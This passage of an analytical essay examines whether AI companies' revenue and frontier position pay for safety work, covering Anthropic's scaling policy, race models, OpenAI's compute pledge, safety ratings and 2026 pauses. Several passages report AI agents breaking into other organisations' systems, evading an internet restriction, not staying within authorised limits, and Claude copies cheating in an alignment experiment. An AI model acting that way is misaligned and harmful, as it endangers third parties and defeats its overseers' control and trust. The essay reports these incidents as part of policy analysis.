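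Anthropic added in a footnote that renting another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need the model itself to study its internal workings or retrain it. *The Checklist*, an essay about how Anthropic might succeed at AI safety, says the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology."

Some safety research does require frontier models, but Anthropic's plans in 2023 also included a good deal of work on smaller ones. Its researchers had already found, in small language models, a mechanism behind part of models' ability to learn from the text in their prompts. They also planned to deliberately train tendencies such as deception into small models, because a small deceptive model can't do much harm.

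Amodei (2026) has since given a stronger reason to want capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, and he compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers do learn more from capable models. But his comparison also seems to imply that researchers could learn little about the dangers that worry him now from the frontier models of 2023, the year Anthropic published its case for studying them.

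In the same essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check safety practices, not do research. But if METR's staff can work inside Anthropic, university researchers could in principle do the same without owning a frontier company. They would need the company's permission or a law requiring it to let them in.

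The access claim also doesn't require a company to be first, or to sell anything. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering Claude to the public. Investors paid for that work, but they presumably would not have paid for many more models without a prospect of sales, so the access claim eventually depends on the funding claim.

### Influence over rivals

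Amodei calls his version of the influence claim a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) defines this as setting an example that competitors have reason to copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check this.

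The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. These documents describe how AI companies will test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. They add that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

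But in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of Anthropic's models. The basic idea was also developed by METR, which builds no frontier models, and Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time only in 2025. METR probably did need a serious AI company to adopt the idea before others would. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front.

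A company's influence can also lower standards. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. When Anthropic weakened its promises in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that others would use this as an excuse to weaken theirs.

### When Anthropic promises to wait

Anthropic's policy originally seemed to promise caution whatever its rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old commitment, under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. A footnote allowed an exception, at first only in an extreme emergency. From the policy's second version, in 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

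Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that the risk to the world depends on every developer. If one company paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

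An appendix to the new policy states the lead claim most exactly. The claim covers what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment to get that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

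Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such models, or will soon have them, can make strong arguments for their safety. It will then wait until its own protection is at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is close behind, which is what people who fear a race worry about most. Anthropic could still choose to wait, and it keeps some protections whatever others do, including its existing safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still includes an appendix on competitors.

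Karnofsky led the rewrite and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in which he speaks for himself, not for Anthropic. His best argument is that the old policy made it harder for staff to be honest about risk. If they had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds, Anthropic might have had to stop training new models. He saw "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not that dangerous, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think staff made unreasonable decisions, but he wants them to be able to report a high risk without shutting the company down.

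Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. They also point out that Anthropic could have promised more without making its promises depend on rivals, for example by committing to a minimum number of safety staff. That would address the obvious weakness in the funding claim, since a company that says it needs revenue for safety could also say how much of that revenue will go to safety.

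### What a lead can buy

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a simple version of the lead claim in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Team i has a capability cᵢ, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level sᵢ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is:

cᵢ − sᵢ

The highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

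If the nearest rival scores 0.5, a team with capability 0.9 can win with a safety level just under 0.4, while a team with capability 0.6 must stay under 0.1. The larger lead allows four times as much safety but still leaves about a 60% chance of disaster. These numbers only illustrate the trade-off and are not estimates of the real odds.

A lead allows this caution but doesn't guarantee it. In the model, the leader uses all of its lead for safety because it wants to avoid disaster and gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. A real company does gain from a wide margin, because a better product attracts customers and investors. It may also underestimate the danger.

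How much a lead improves safety also depends on how much the teams mind losing to one another, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (e). At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and the leader's safety level can't exceed its lead. With less enmity, the limit is the lead divided by e, so a leader 0.4 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8 when e is 0.5. The rival could still win by taking more risk, but it would then have at best a 40% chance of a good result. If it loses, it has an 80% chance of a result half as good, so it gains nothing by taking the extra risk.

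Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they found that information also increases the danger. The table gives the winner's average safety level when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its highest.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
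|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With n teams, the safety level is 1/n when no team knows where any team stands, and 1/(n + 1) when every team knows where all of them stand. The second figure is the average gap between the best team and the next best, which shrinks as more teams join. Teams without this information can't tell whether they are ahead, so each takes a moderate amount of care, whereas a leader that knows its lead is small cuts its safety to match.

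This complicates Anthropic's promise to wait, which applies only when it has clear evidence about its rivals. Such evidence would help a company with a large lead slow down, but it could make a close race more dangerous. Embedded evaluators are different because they would mainly reveal how careful a company is, whereas the model's result concerns only what teams know about capability.

The model also assumes a single race with one winner, while real companies release a series of AI systems and several companies can succeed at once. In the model, safety always slows a company down, but some safety work improves products. Anthropic thinks that methods for making AI systems more honest and helpful are often commercially valuable, and a company doesn't need a lead to adopt them.

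### Objections to the frontier strategy

A company that enters the race adds a team, and in the table, a third team reduces the winner's average safety from 0.33 to 0.25 when everybody is informed. A careful newcomer has to make up for that, perhaps by getting far ahead or by inventing methods that make safety easier for everyone. Anthropic accepted in 2023 that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It answered that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, and that it had held Claude back until the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller.

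Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude is evidence of restraint, but the company made it before it had a business to protect. A successful product also puts pressure on competitors, even if its maker publishes nothing about it. Amodei admits that a race to the top works best for the leader, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Supporters reply that others would have built the same systems anyway. Several rich companies were already working on AI, so it would plausibly have developed in the same general direction, but it is hard to test whether it would have developed as fast. OpenAI gave a different answer in 2019. It said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to put safety first. A merger would reduce the number of teams, but OpenAI and Anthropic have remained rivals.

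Every competitor can make the same argument. If each company believes it is more careful than the others, each has a reason to stay ahead, though at most one can be right, and together they may race as fast as companies that don't care about safety. Karnofsky thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He declines to name them, and they might say the same about Anthropic.

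The same problem arises between countries. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he supports limits on the chips that China can buy. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called the proposal to slow down a "Cold War playbook", and that China's Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A Chinese company could therefore argue that it must stay ahead of American ones. Outsiders should judge companies by things they can check, though such claims may not all be equally true. Amodei's offer to let evaluators in, which Altman matched, is a reasonable response.

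Investors' money brings influence, and Anthropic's need to stay at the frontier changed what it was willing to do before any investor asked for anything. Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, and Kurko (2025) notes in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that the company had earlier opposed funding from authoritarian regimes. In the Gulf memo, Amodei conceded that taking the money could "enrich dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it".

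*Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes reports that investors in two funding rounds could reclaim tens of billions of dollars unless OpenAI removed its non-profit's control by certain dates. In 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, but Altman's letter to staff suggested dropping the limit on profits, which he said "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". OpenAI's controlling non-profit and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose Anthropic's board, are unusual structures meant to protect the companies. The history of OpenAI's profit cap suggests that such structures can come under pressure when a company needs to raise more money.

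In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak complained that the company had said nothing about incentives. He wrote that its founders and employees, as well as its funders, would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that the company needed to explain why it would resist them.

### Will anyone ever spend the lead?

A company's lead is useful for safety only if the company eventually gives some of it up by slowing down. But every year, waiting looks better, because a company that stays ahead for another year can do more research and have more influence when it finally slows down.

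Karnofsky gives another reason to doubt that the moment will come. He expects a long period in which companies can neither show that their models are safe nor convince the public that they are dangerous. He thinks most people would see a pause during that period as crying wolf. He doesn't rule out a pause that would "sound the alarm" in the right conditions, but he does "not believe that any frontier AI company will actually unilaterally pause" or slow down much because of a policy like Anthropic's. His prediction includes his own employer, and it badly weakens the lead claim as a reason to trust any of these companies.

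Amodei's September essay seems at first to show a leading company deciding to use its lead to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

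The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was letting evaluators in. The slowdown would need agreement among companies in democratic countries and then, if possible, with governments such as China's. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Under his proposal, everybody would slow down together, so the leader would keep its lead. Alberto mentions that some readers saw the essay as marketing before Anthropic's public share sale, while others thought it did not go nearly far enough.

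The proposal may be sincere, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that Anthropic must stay ahead. If Anthropic will slow down only if every rival does, it needs agreement and verification more than it needs a lead. A lead may help it get that agreement, because an offer to slow down is more convincing from a company that would otherwise win. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Trump, however, rejected a slowdown.

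In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also proposed laws to limit how fast companies let AI improve itself, and said Anthropic had begun to follow similar principles voluntarily. Both companies reported pausing some of their work in the summer of 2026, but a company loses much less from a delay of a few weeks to fix a known fault than from one long enough for a rival to catch up.

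### Cooperating, or keeping out of the market

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, treated safety as a problem of cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies have ordinary commercial and legal reasons to make safe products, but competition can still push them all to invest less in safety than they would like. They thought cooperation more likely when companies trust one another, all gain from cooperating, lose little if others fail to cooperate, gain little by cheating, and all suffer if cooperation fails.

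Evaluators could help companies check their rivals' conduct, which would give them more reason to trust each other and let them discover cheating sooner. Joint safety research would also help, since it gives every participant something to lose. Karnofsky is much less hopeful and says he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated doesn't expect to suffer when cooperation fails, and a rival's restraint gives it a chance to win. Agreements between companies to slow down may also break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants governments to take part.

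Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024, rejected the idea that a company has to sell AI along the way to pay for safety. One of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, had co-written OpenAI's 2019 announcement. The new company said it would build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would keep its safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It still had to raise money from investors, and because it meant to work on very advanced AI, it accepted a version of the access claim.

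Like OpenAI in 2019, the company plans to put technology before products. OpenAI began selling access to its models the following year. A company without customers avoids the pressure to release something every few months, but it depends entirely on its investors. If they lose patience, it will have to find customers or shut down.

### How far the comparison with platforms goes

The funding claim is weak in both industries because a company that can afford safety may not pay for it. Facebook could afford more Burmese-speaking reviewers and more engineers for Instagram long before it hired them, and an AI company with a long lead could likewise use it to develop new products. Companies in both industries also decide what counts as safety and how much is enough, while asking the public to trust them to use their advantage well.

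A lead in AI is much less secure than Facebook's position was. People stayed on Facebook because their friends were there. A business that uses Claude can switch to a rival's model with far less trouble, and a frontier model may fall behind within months. Facebook had profits that it did not need to spend on fighting competitors, while a frontier company has to put much of its money into the next model to keep its place. The frontier company has a stronger reason than Facebook had to please its customers, but fewer spare resources for protecting everyone else.

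AI companies claim that safety research requires access to the most capable models, and this claim has no good equivalent among social media platforms. A small forum can study and remove its own spam without running the world's largest social network, but a researcher who wants to know whether the most capable AI models deceive people can't find out by studying a weak one. For some kinds of research, this makes the AI companies' case stronger than Zuckerberg's, though it only supports being near the frontier, not dominating a market.

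Rivals' carelessness also matters more in AI than in social media. If Twitter moderated badly, most of the harm fell on Twitter's users, and Facebook could still protect its own. If a careless company's model helps someone release a dangerous virus, Anthropic's customers are in as much danger as anyone else. This is a serious argument against one company pausing alone, and also an argument for rules that bind every company at once, since the leader's safety spending would not protect people from the other companies' models.

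Finally, the AI companies have used the argument to decide what to do, while Zuckerberg used it only as a defence. Anthropic's founders left one frontier company and started another because they believed careful people should be at the frontier. If they were wrong about their influence or their willingness to wait, they added a competitor to a race they considered dangerous.

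## Has safety work at AI companies grown with their revenue?

If revenue pays for safety research, safety work should grow as an AI company earns more. OpenAI and Anthropic should be a good test because their revenues have gone from small to enormous in three years. But no audited figure for their safety spending appears to be public, so the evidence comes from staff numbers, promises of computing power, grants, independent ratings, and what the companies did when safety conflicted with a launch.

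The revenue is better documented. The table gives each company's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | – |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | about $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | about $9 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | $50 billion to $70 billion | about $68 billion |

The companies supplied the figures up to 2025. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's full-year 2023 revenue at $41 million. Anthropic's 2026 figure is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion given in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's 2026 figure is much less certain. An October Reuters report, relayed in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, cited an unnamed source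 who put it at $50 billion, but Axios had reported nearly $70 billion a few weeks earlier.

A fast-growing company's run rate is higher than the annual revenue in its accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarises OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025, which show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Revenue therefore covered less than 40% of costs, and investors covered the rest, including most of whatever OpenAI spent on safety. Anthropic is closer to breaking even, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. But most of its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments also came from investors.

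### What the accounts leave out

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It was the first frontier AI company to go public, so the prospectus was an opportunity to disclose a safety budget. Mint's list of the most striking numbers in it covers computing contracts, programmers' output and the founders' votes, but not safety spending. The headline figures from OpenAI's leaked accounts don't include a safety budget either. American accounting rules don't require companies to disclose one, and at both companies the cost would presumably be spread over research, engineering and policy, as it is at Meta.

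Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. One percent of that spending, about $90 million, would fund a lot of safety research, but readers can't tell from the total whether Anthropic spent that much on it.

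Staff numbers allow a rough check. Anthropic had around 40 people in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, and now has more than 5,000, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. It isn't clear how many of them work on safety. But Mint reports that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, and the number of safety staff almost certainly didn't keep pace with revenue over that time. For it to keep pace, safety staff's share of the workforce would have had to become 4.7 times as large, for example by rising from 10% to 47%.

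As at Meta, this doesn't necessarily mean that protection got worse. Research on detecting deception is mostly a fixed cost, unlike catching customers who misuse Claude, and AI now does some of the work people used to do. Anthropic says Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but if useful work grew by even a small fraction of that, outsiders will learn less and less from headcount.

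Grants to outside researchers have been tiny compared with revenue. OpenAI offered $10 million for alignment research in December 2023, with help from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and committed $7.5 million to an international alignment fund in February 2026. OpenAI's revenue run rate grew tenfold between the two, though these are individual programmes, not yearly totals. Anthropic's prospectus includes a larger commitment of $200 million to study AI's effects on the economy and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That research is worth doing, but it does not address how to control a model.

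### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It announced a Superalignment team that aimed to solve the problem within that time, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran alignment research.

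The promise covered only computing power secured "to date", which made it much smaller than it sounded. OpenAI later put its computing power at about 0.2 gigawatts of electricity in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the 2023 figure is a fair guide to what it had secured that July, the promise amounted to 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of its computing power two years later. The promise would be larger if "secured" also covered chips on order. OpenAI set no yearly amounts, so before 2027 it could fall far behind without clearly breaking the promise.

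OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the 20% of compute it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

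Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed with a longer defence of its safety record. Leike's public complaint about chips matches what former staff told Fortune, though they spoke anonymously and may have had grievances. OpenAI could have rebutted both accounts by disclosing how much computing power the team had received, but neither reply included that figure.

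Other safety staff also left OpenAI that year, while its revenue run rate tripled. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, told Fortune in August that the number of people working mainly on the safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was a critic's estimate, and OpenAI may have counted more people as working on safety.

Growth can make a promise like this harder to keep. In both 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's run rate was roughly $10 billion for each gigawatt of computing power. At that average, the 0.04 gigawatts could have earned about $400 million a year by serving customers, while a fifth of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 could have earned about $4 billion. The cost would be lower if some of the chips would otherwise have sat idle or gone to research that never made money. But a company gives up more revenue by assigning chips to a safety team when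 it has customers eager to use them.

### Charities that own shares

OpenAI's growth funds charity more directly through the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In a reorganisation in October 2025, the Foundation received a stake of 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", roughly protection against the dangers AI creates.

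The OpenAI Foundation's first grants were far smaller than its $25 billion commitment. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 community non-profits, which was 0.16% of the commitment. That money was not for safety research. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, partly on AI resilience. A new foundation can't sensibly give away billions in its first few months, so the slow start isn't damning, but the $1 billion would still be only 4% of the commitment.

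The Foundation has a conflict of interest because its wealth consists mainly of OpenAI shares. The Paypers reports that OpenAI is seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the Foundation still owned 26% and a safety delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose more than $3 billion on paper, three times the minimum it planned to spend in a year. (New investors have presumably reduced its percentage, so the loss would be somewhat smaller.) The Foundation has a duty to put its mission first, but a decision that serves the mission could leave it with much less to give away.

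Anthropic has a similar arrangement, in which a wholly owned subsidiary holds 846,840,960 Anthropic shares for public benefit. According to Mint, that is just under 5% of the company, counting shares it may still have to issue. The holding was worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The board can add up to another 2% each time the share price rises by half. The founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their own shares.

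If a small part of this money reached independent safety researchers, it would far exceed their current funding. But shares can't fund research until someone sells them. Anthropic also controls its subsidiary, and researchers who want to show that Claude is dangerous may prefer a funder that Anthropic doesn't own.

### Could outsiders have done the research?

The access claim is easier to test than the funding claim, because Anthropic publishes much of its research. In April 2026 it described an experiment in which nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model acted as automated alignment researchers, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. They worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. This stands in for the problem people may face in supervising AI more capable than they are.

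Anthropic scored each method by the share of the gap it closed:

score = (result − weak) / (best − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "best" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and "result" is its accuracy after training on the teacher's faulty ones. If weak is 60%, best is 80%, and result is 75%, the score is 0.75.

Anthropic's human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The copies of Claude then reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The copies also tried to cheat, for instance by getting correct answers without using the teacher. Their best method carried over well to new mathematics problems but less well to coding. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on one of its own commercial models.

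Outsiders could have done most of this work. The weak and strong models were small open ones from Alibaba's Qwen family, which anybody can download, and anybody could pay to use Claude. Many university departments could afford $18,000. Only the trial on Anthropic's commercial model had to take place inside the company. That trial was valuable because without it the method would have looked much more useful than it was. The study is much stronger evidence that safety researchers benefit from capable models than that they have to own one.

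In its other study, Anthropic looked at verbalizable representations, which are patterns inside a model that the model can put into words. Researchers can't study these patterns in a model if they only rent access to it. Outsiders could develop and test similar methods on open models, whose internal workings are available to everyone, but they couldn't check whether Claude works in the same way. Anthropic's researchers have an advantage here, though the company could share it by giving outsiders access to Claude's internal workings.

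### Do richer companies get better ratings?

A panel of academics and governance experts grades AI companies twice a year for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, wants the grades to put pressure on companies. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and six subjects, including current harms, risk assessment and governance.

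Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ and a score of 2.66 out of 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Google's parent company is far richer than Anthropic or OpenAI. Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, ranked fourth. In the previous edition, it ranked sixth, one place behind Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese company (Fortune, 2025).

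Elon Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh and got an F, with a score of 0.65 according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A month before the index came out, xAI's owner, SpaceX, had raised $75 billion on the stock market. The panel had probably gathered much of its evidence before then, but xAI had already raised billions of its own. Being small didn't guarantee a good score either, as France's Mistral came last.

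Anthropic's safety grade has not risen with its revenue, although the company is the best example for anyone who thinks growth and safety go together. It has the highest rating and has grown faster than almost any company in history, but it already ranked first in December 2025, when its annual run rate was about $9 billion. By the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was running at about $46 billion a year, and its grade was still a C+. Its founders' original aims seem to explain its position better than its income does, since, as Nolan points out, it had a safety team before it had a product.

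eWeek notes that the grades don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. The panel relies on public documents and on companies' answers to a survey, which only five of the eight companies completed for the December edition. A company that writes good reports may therefore get a better grade than one that is equally careful but discloses less. An institute that campaigns for stricter control may also choose stricter graders, which could explain why no company gets an A but not why some companies rank above others.

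Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) supports one of the panel's complaints. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which took the top four places, have become richer, but the article reports that all four have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

### What Anthropic says safety has cost it

A company can also show that it takes safety seriously by giving up sales. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, listed decisions he thought were inconsistent with Anthropic's stated concern about AI, including its enormous computing deals and its weakened promise to pause. Amodei replied with a list of costly things Anthropic had done for safety, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

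Amodei's best example is Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards. In the meantime it offered them to selected organisations, which could use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. If he is right, Anthropic used some of its lead to be careful, as the lead claim predicts.

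Amodei also wrote that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block a lot of legitimate biology, and that competitors advertise their looser filters to Anthropic's customers. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. This may serve its interests as well as its principles, since Chinese AI companies are its rivals. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks Anthropic had to take several of them for other reasons.

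Anthropic also estimated in the prospectus that between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. On revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months, that would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers. Amodei says Anthropic is cracking down on this at considerable expense. Like Meta, which internally estimated its income from scam advertisements, Anthropic knew roughly how much it earned from customers it should have turned away. Anthropic at least told its investors, though a company selling shares has legal reasons to do so.

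### The pauses of 2026

Both companies interrupted some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. The table leaves out the technical details of the incidents.

| Company | What it did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | In July, agents it was testing broke into another company's systems |
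| Anthropic, summer | Stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
| OpenAI, September | Said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

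OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of these steps themselves. The Wall Street Journal revealed the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also wrote in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express.

Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers, or about 3% of its present workforce, to security, reliability and privacy work. If each costs $1 million a year, together they cost less per year than the company earned in an average day in the third quarter. Some of them would not count as safety staff under a strict definition, because they do work that any large software company would need, such as keeping its products online.

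The pauses' effect on revenue is hard to see. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than its second-quarter revenue, despite the pauses. Growth had been much faster in the second quarter, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to strong competition and customers' dislike of several Claude models. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to The Paypers' account of the Reuters report, OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated after the launch. OpenAI later shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1, which may prove more expensive than the pauses because the company gave up a planned product as well as training time.

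### Wealth, a lead, incidents or outside pressure?

Wealth made the pauses affordable. A start-up with three months of cash left would find it much harder to stop training for several weeks. But wealth doesn't explain when the pauses happened. Both companies had billions of dollars in June 2026, before either had paused anything, and neither suddenly got more in July.

But companies with more money also take on commitments that make a pause expensive. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, or more than $1.3 billion a week. Anthropic can move chips from training to serving customers if there is enough demand, but a long company-wide pause would leave it paying for capacity it could not use.

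Being ahead of competitors explains the delay to Mythos better than it explains anything OpenAI did. OpenAI paused while Anthropic was close behind or, on some measures, ahead. After the companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House in September, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled this better. Anthropic's own history also counts against the remark, since it held back the first Claude when OpenAI was ahead.

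The timing of the safety work matches incidents most closely. OpenAI's three steps and Anthropic's summer pauses all came within weeks or months of a model doing something its developers had not authorised. Mythos is a partial exception, because Anthropic acted on what the models could do before anyone had used them to cause a known disaster.

Outside pressure is harder to separate from the incidents. Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter quiet for long. Congress and the FTC were both making inquiries by September. But OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests, and it could have released the model anyway, though that would have been risky with regulators already watching. Anthropic was also about to sell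 shares, and investors could sue if it failed to warn them about a known weakness that later led to a disaster.

These responses were much faster than Facebook's in Myanmar, where years of private warnings produced only a few more reviewers. The AI companies may care more about safety, but they may also have acted faster because an agent that escapes its restrictions threatens the company that built it. Such an agent could damage the company's systems, attack its customers or expose it to lawsuits, whereas the people most at risk in Myanmar had no such power over Facebook. The pauses are therefore better evidence that AI companies will act when their own control is at stake than that they will act when the harm falls on strangers.

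Anthropic's prospectus doesn't suggest that longer pauses are likely. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will slow down only if the whole industry does, the same position Amodei took in his September essay. He also thinks its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Under that plan, much of the company's new wealth would go towards the kind of progress that Amodei wants the industry to slow.

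Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan about a struggle to preserve its safety culture as it grew. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. The budget figures available to outsiders are not enough to settle the disagreement.

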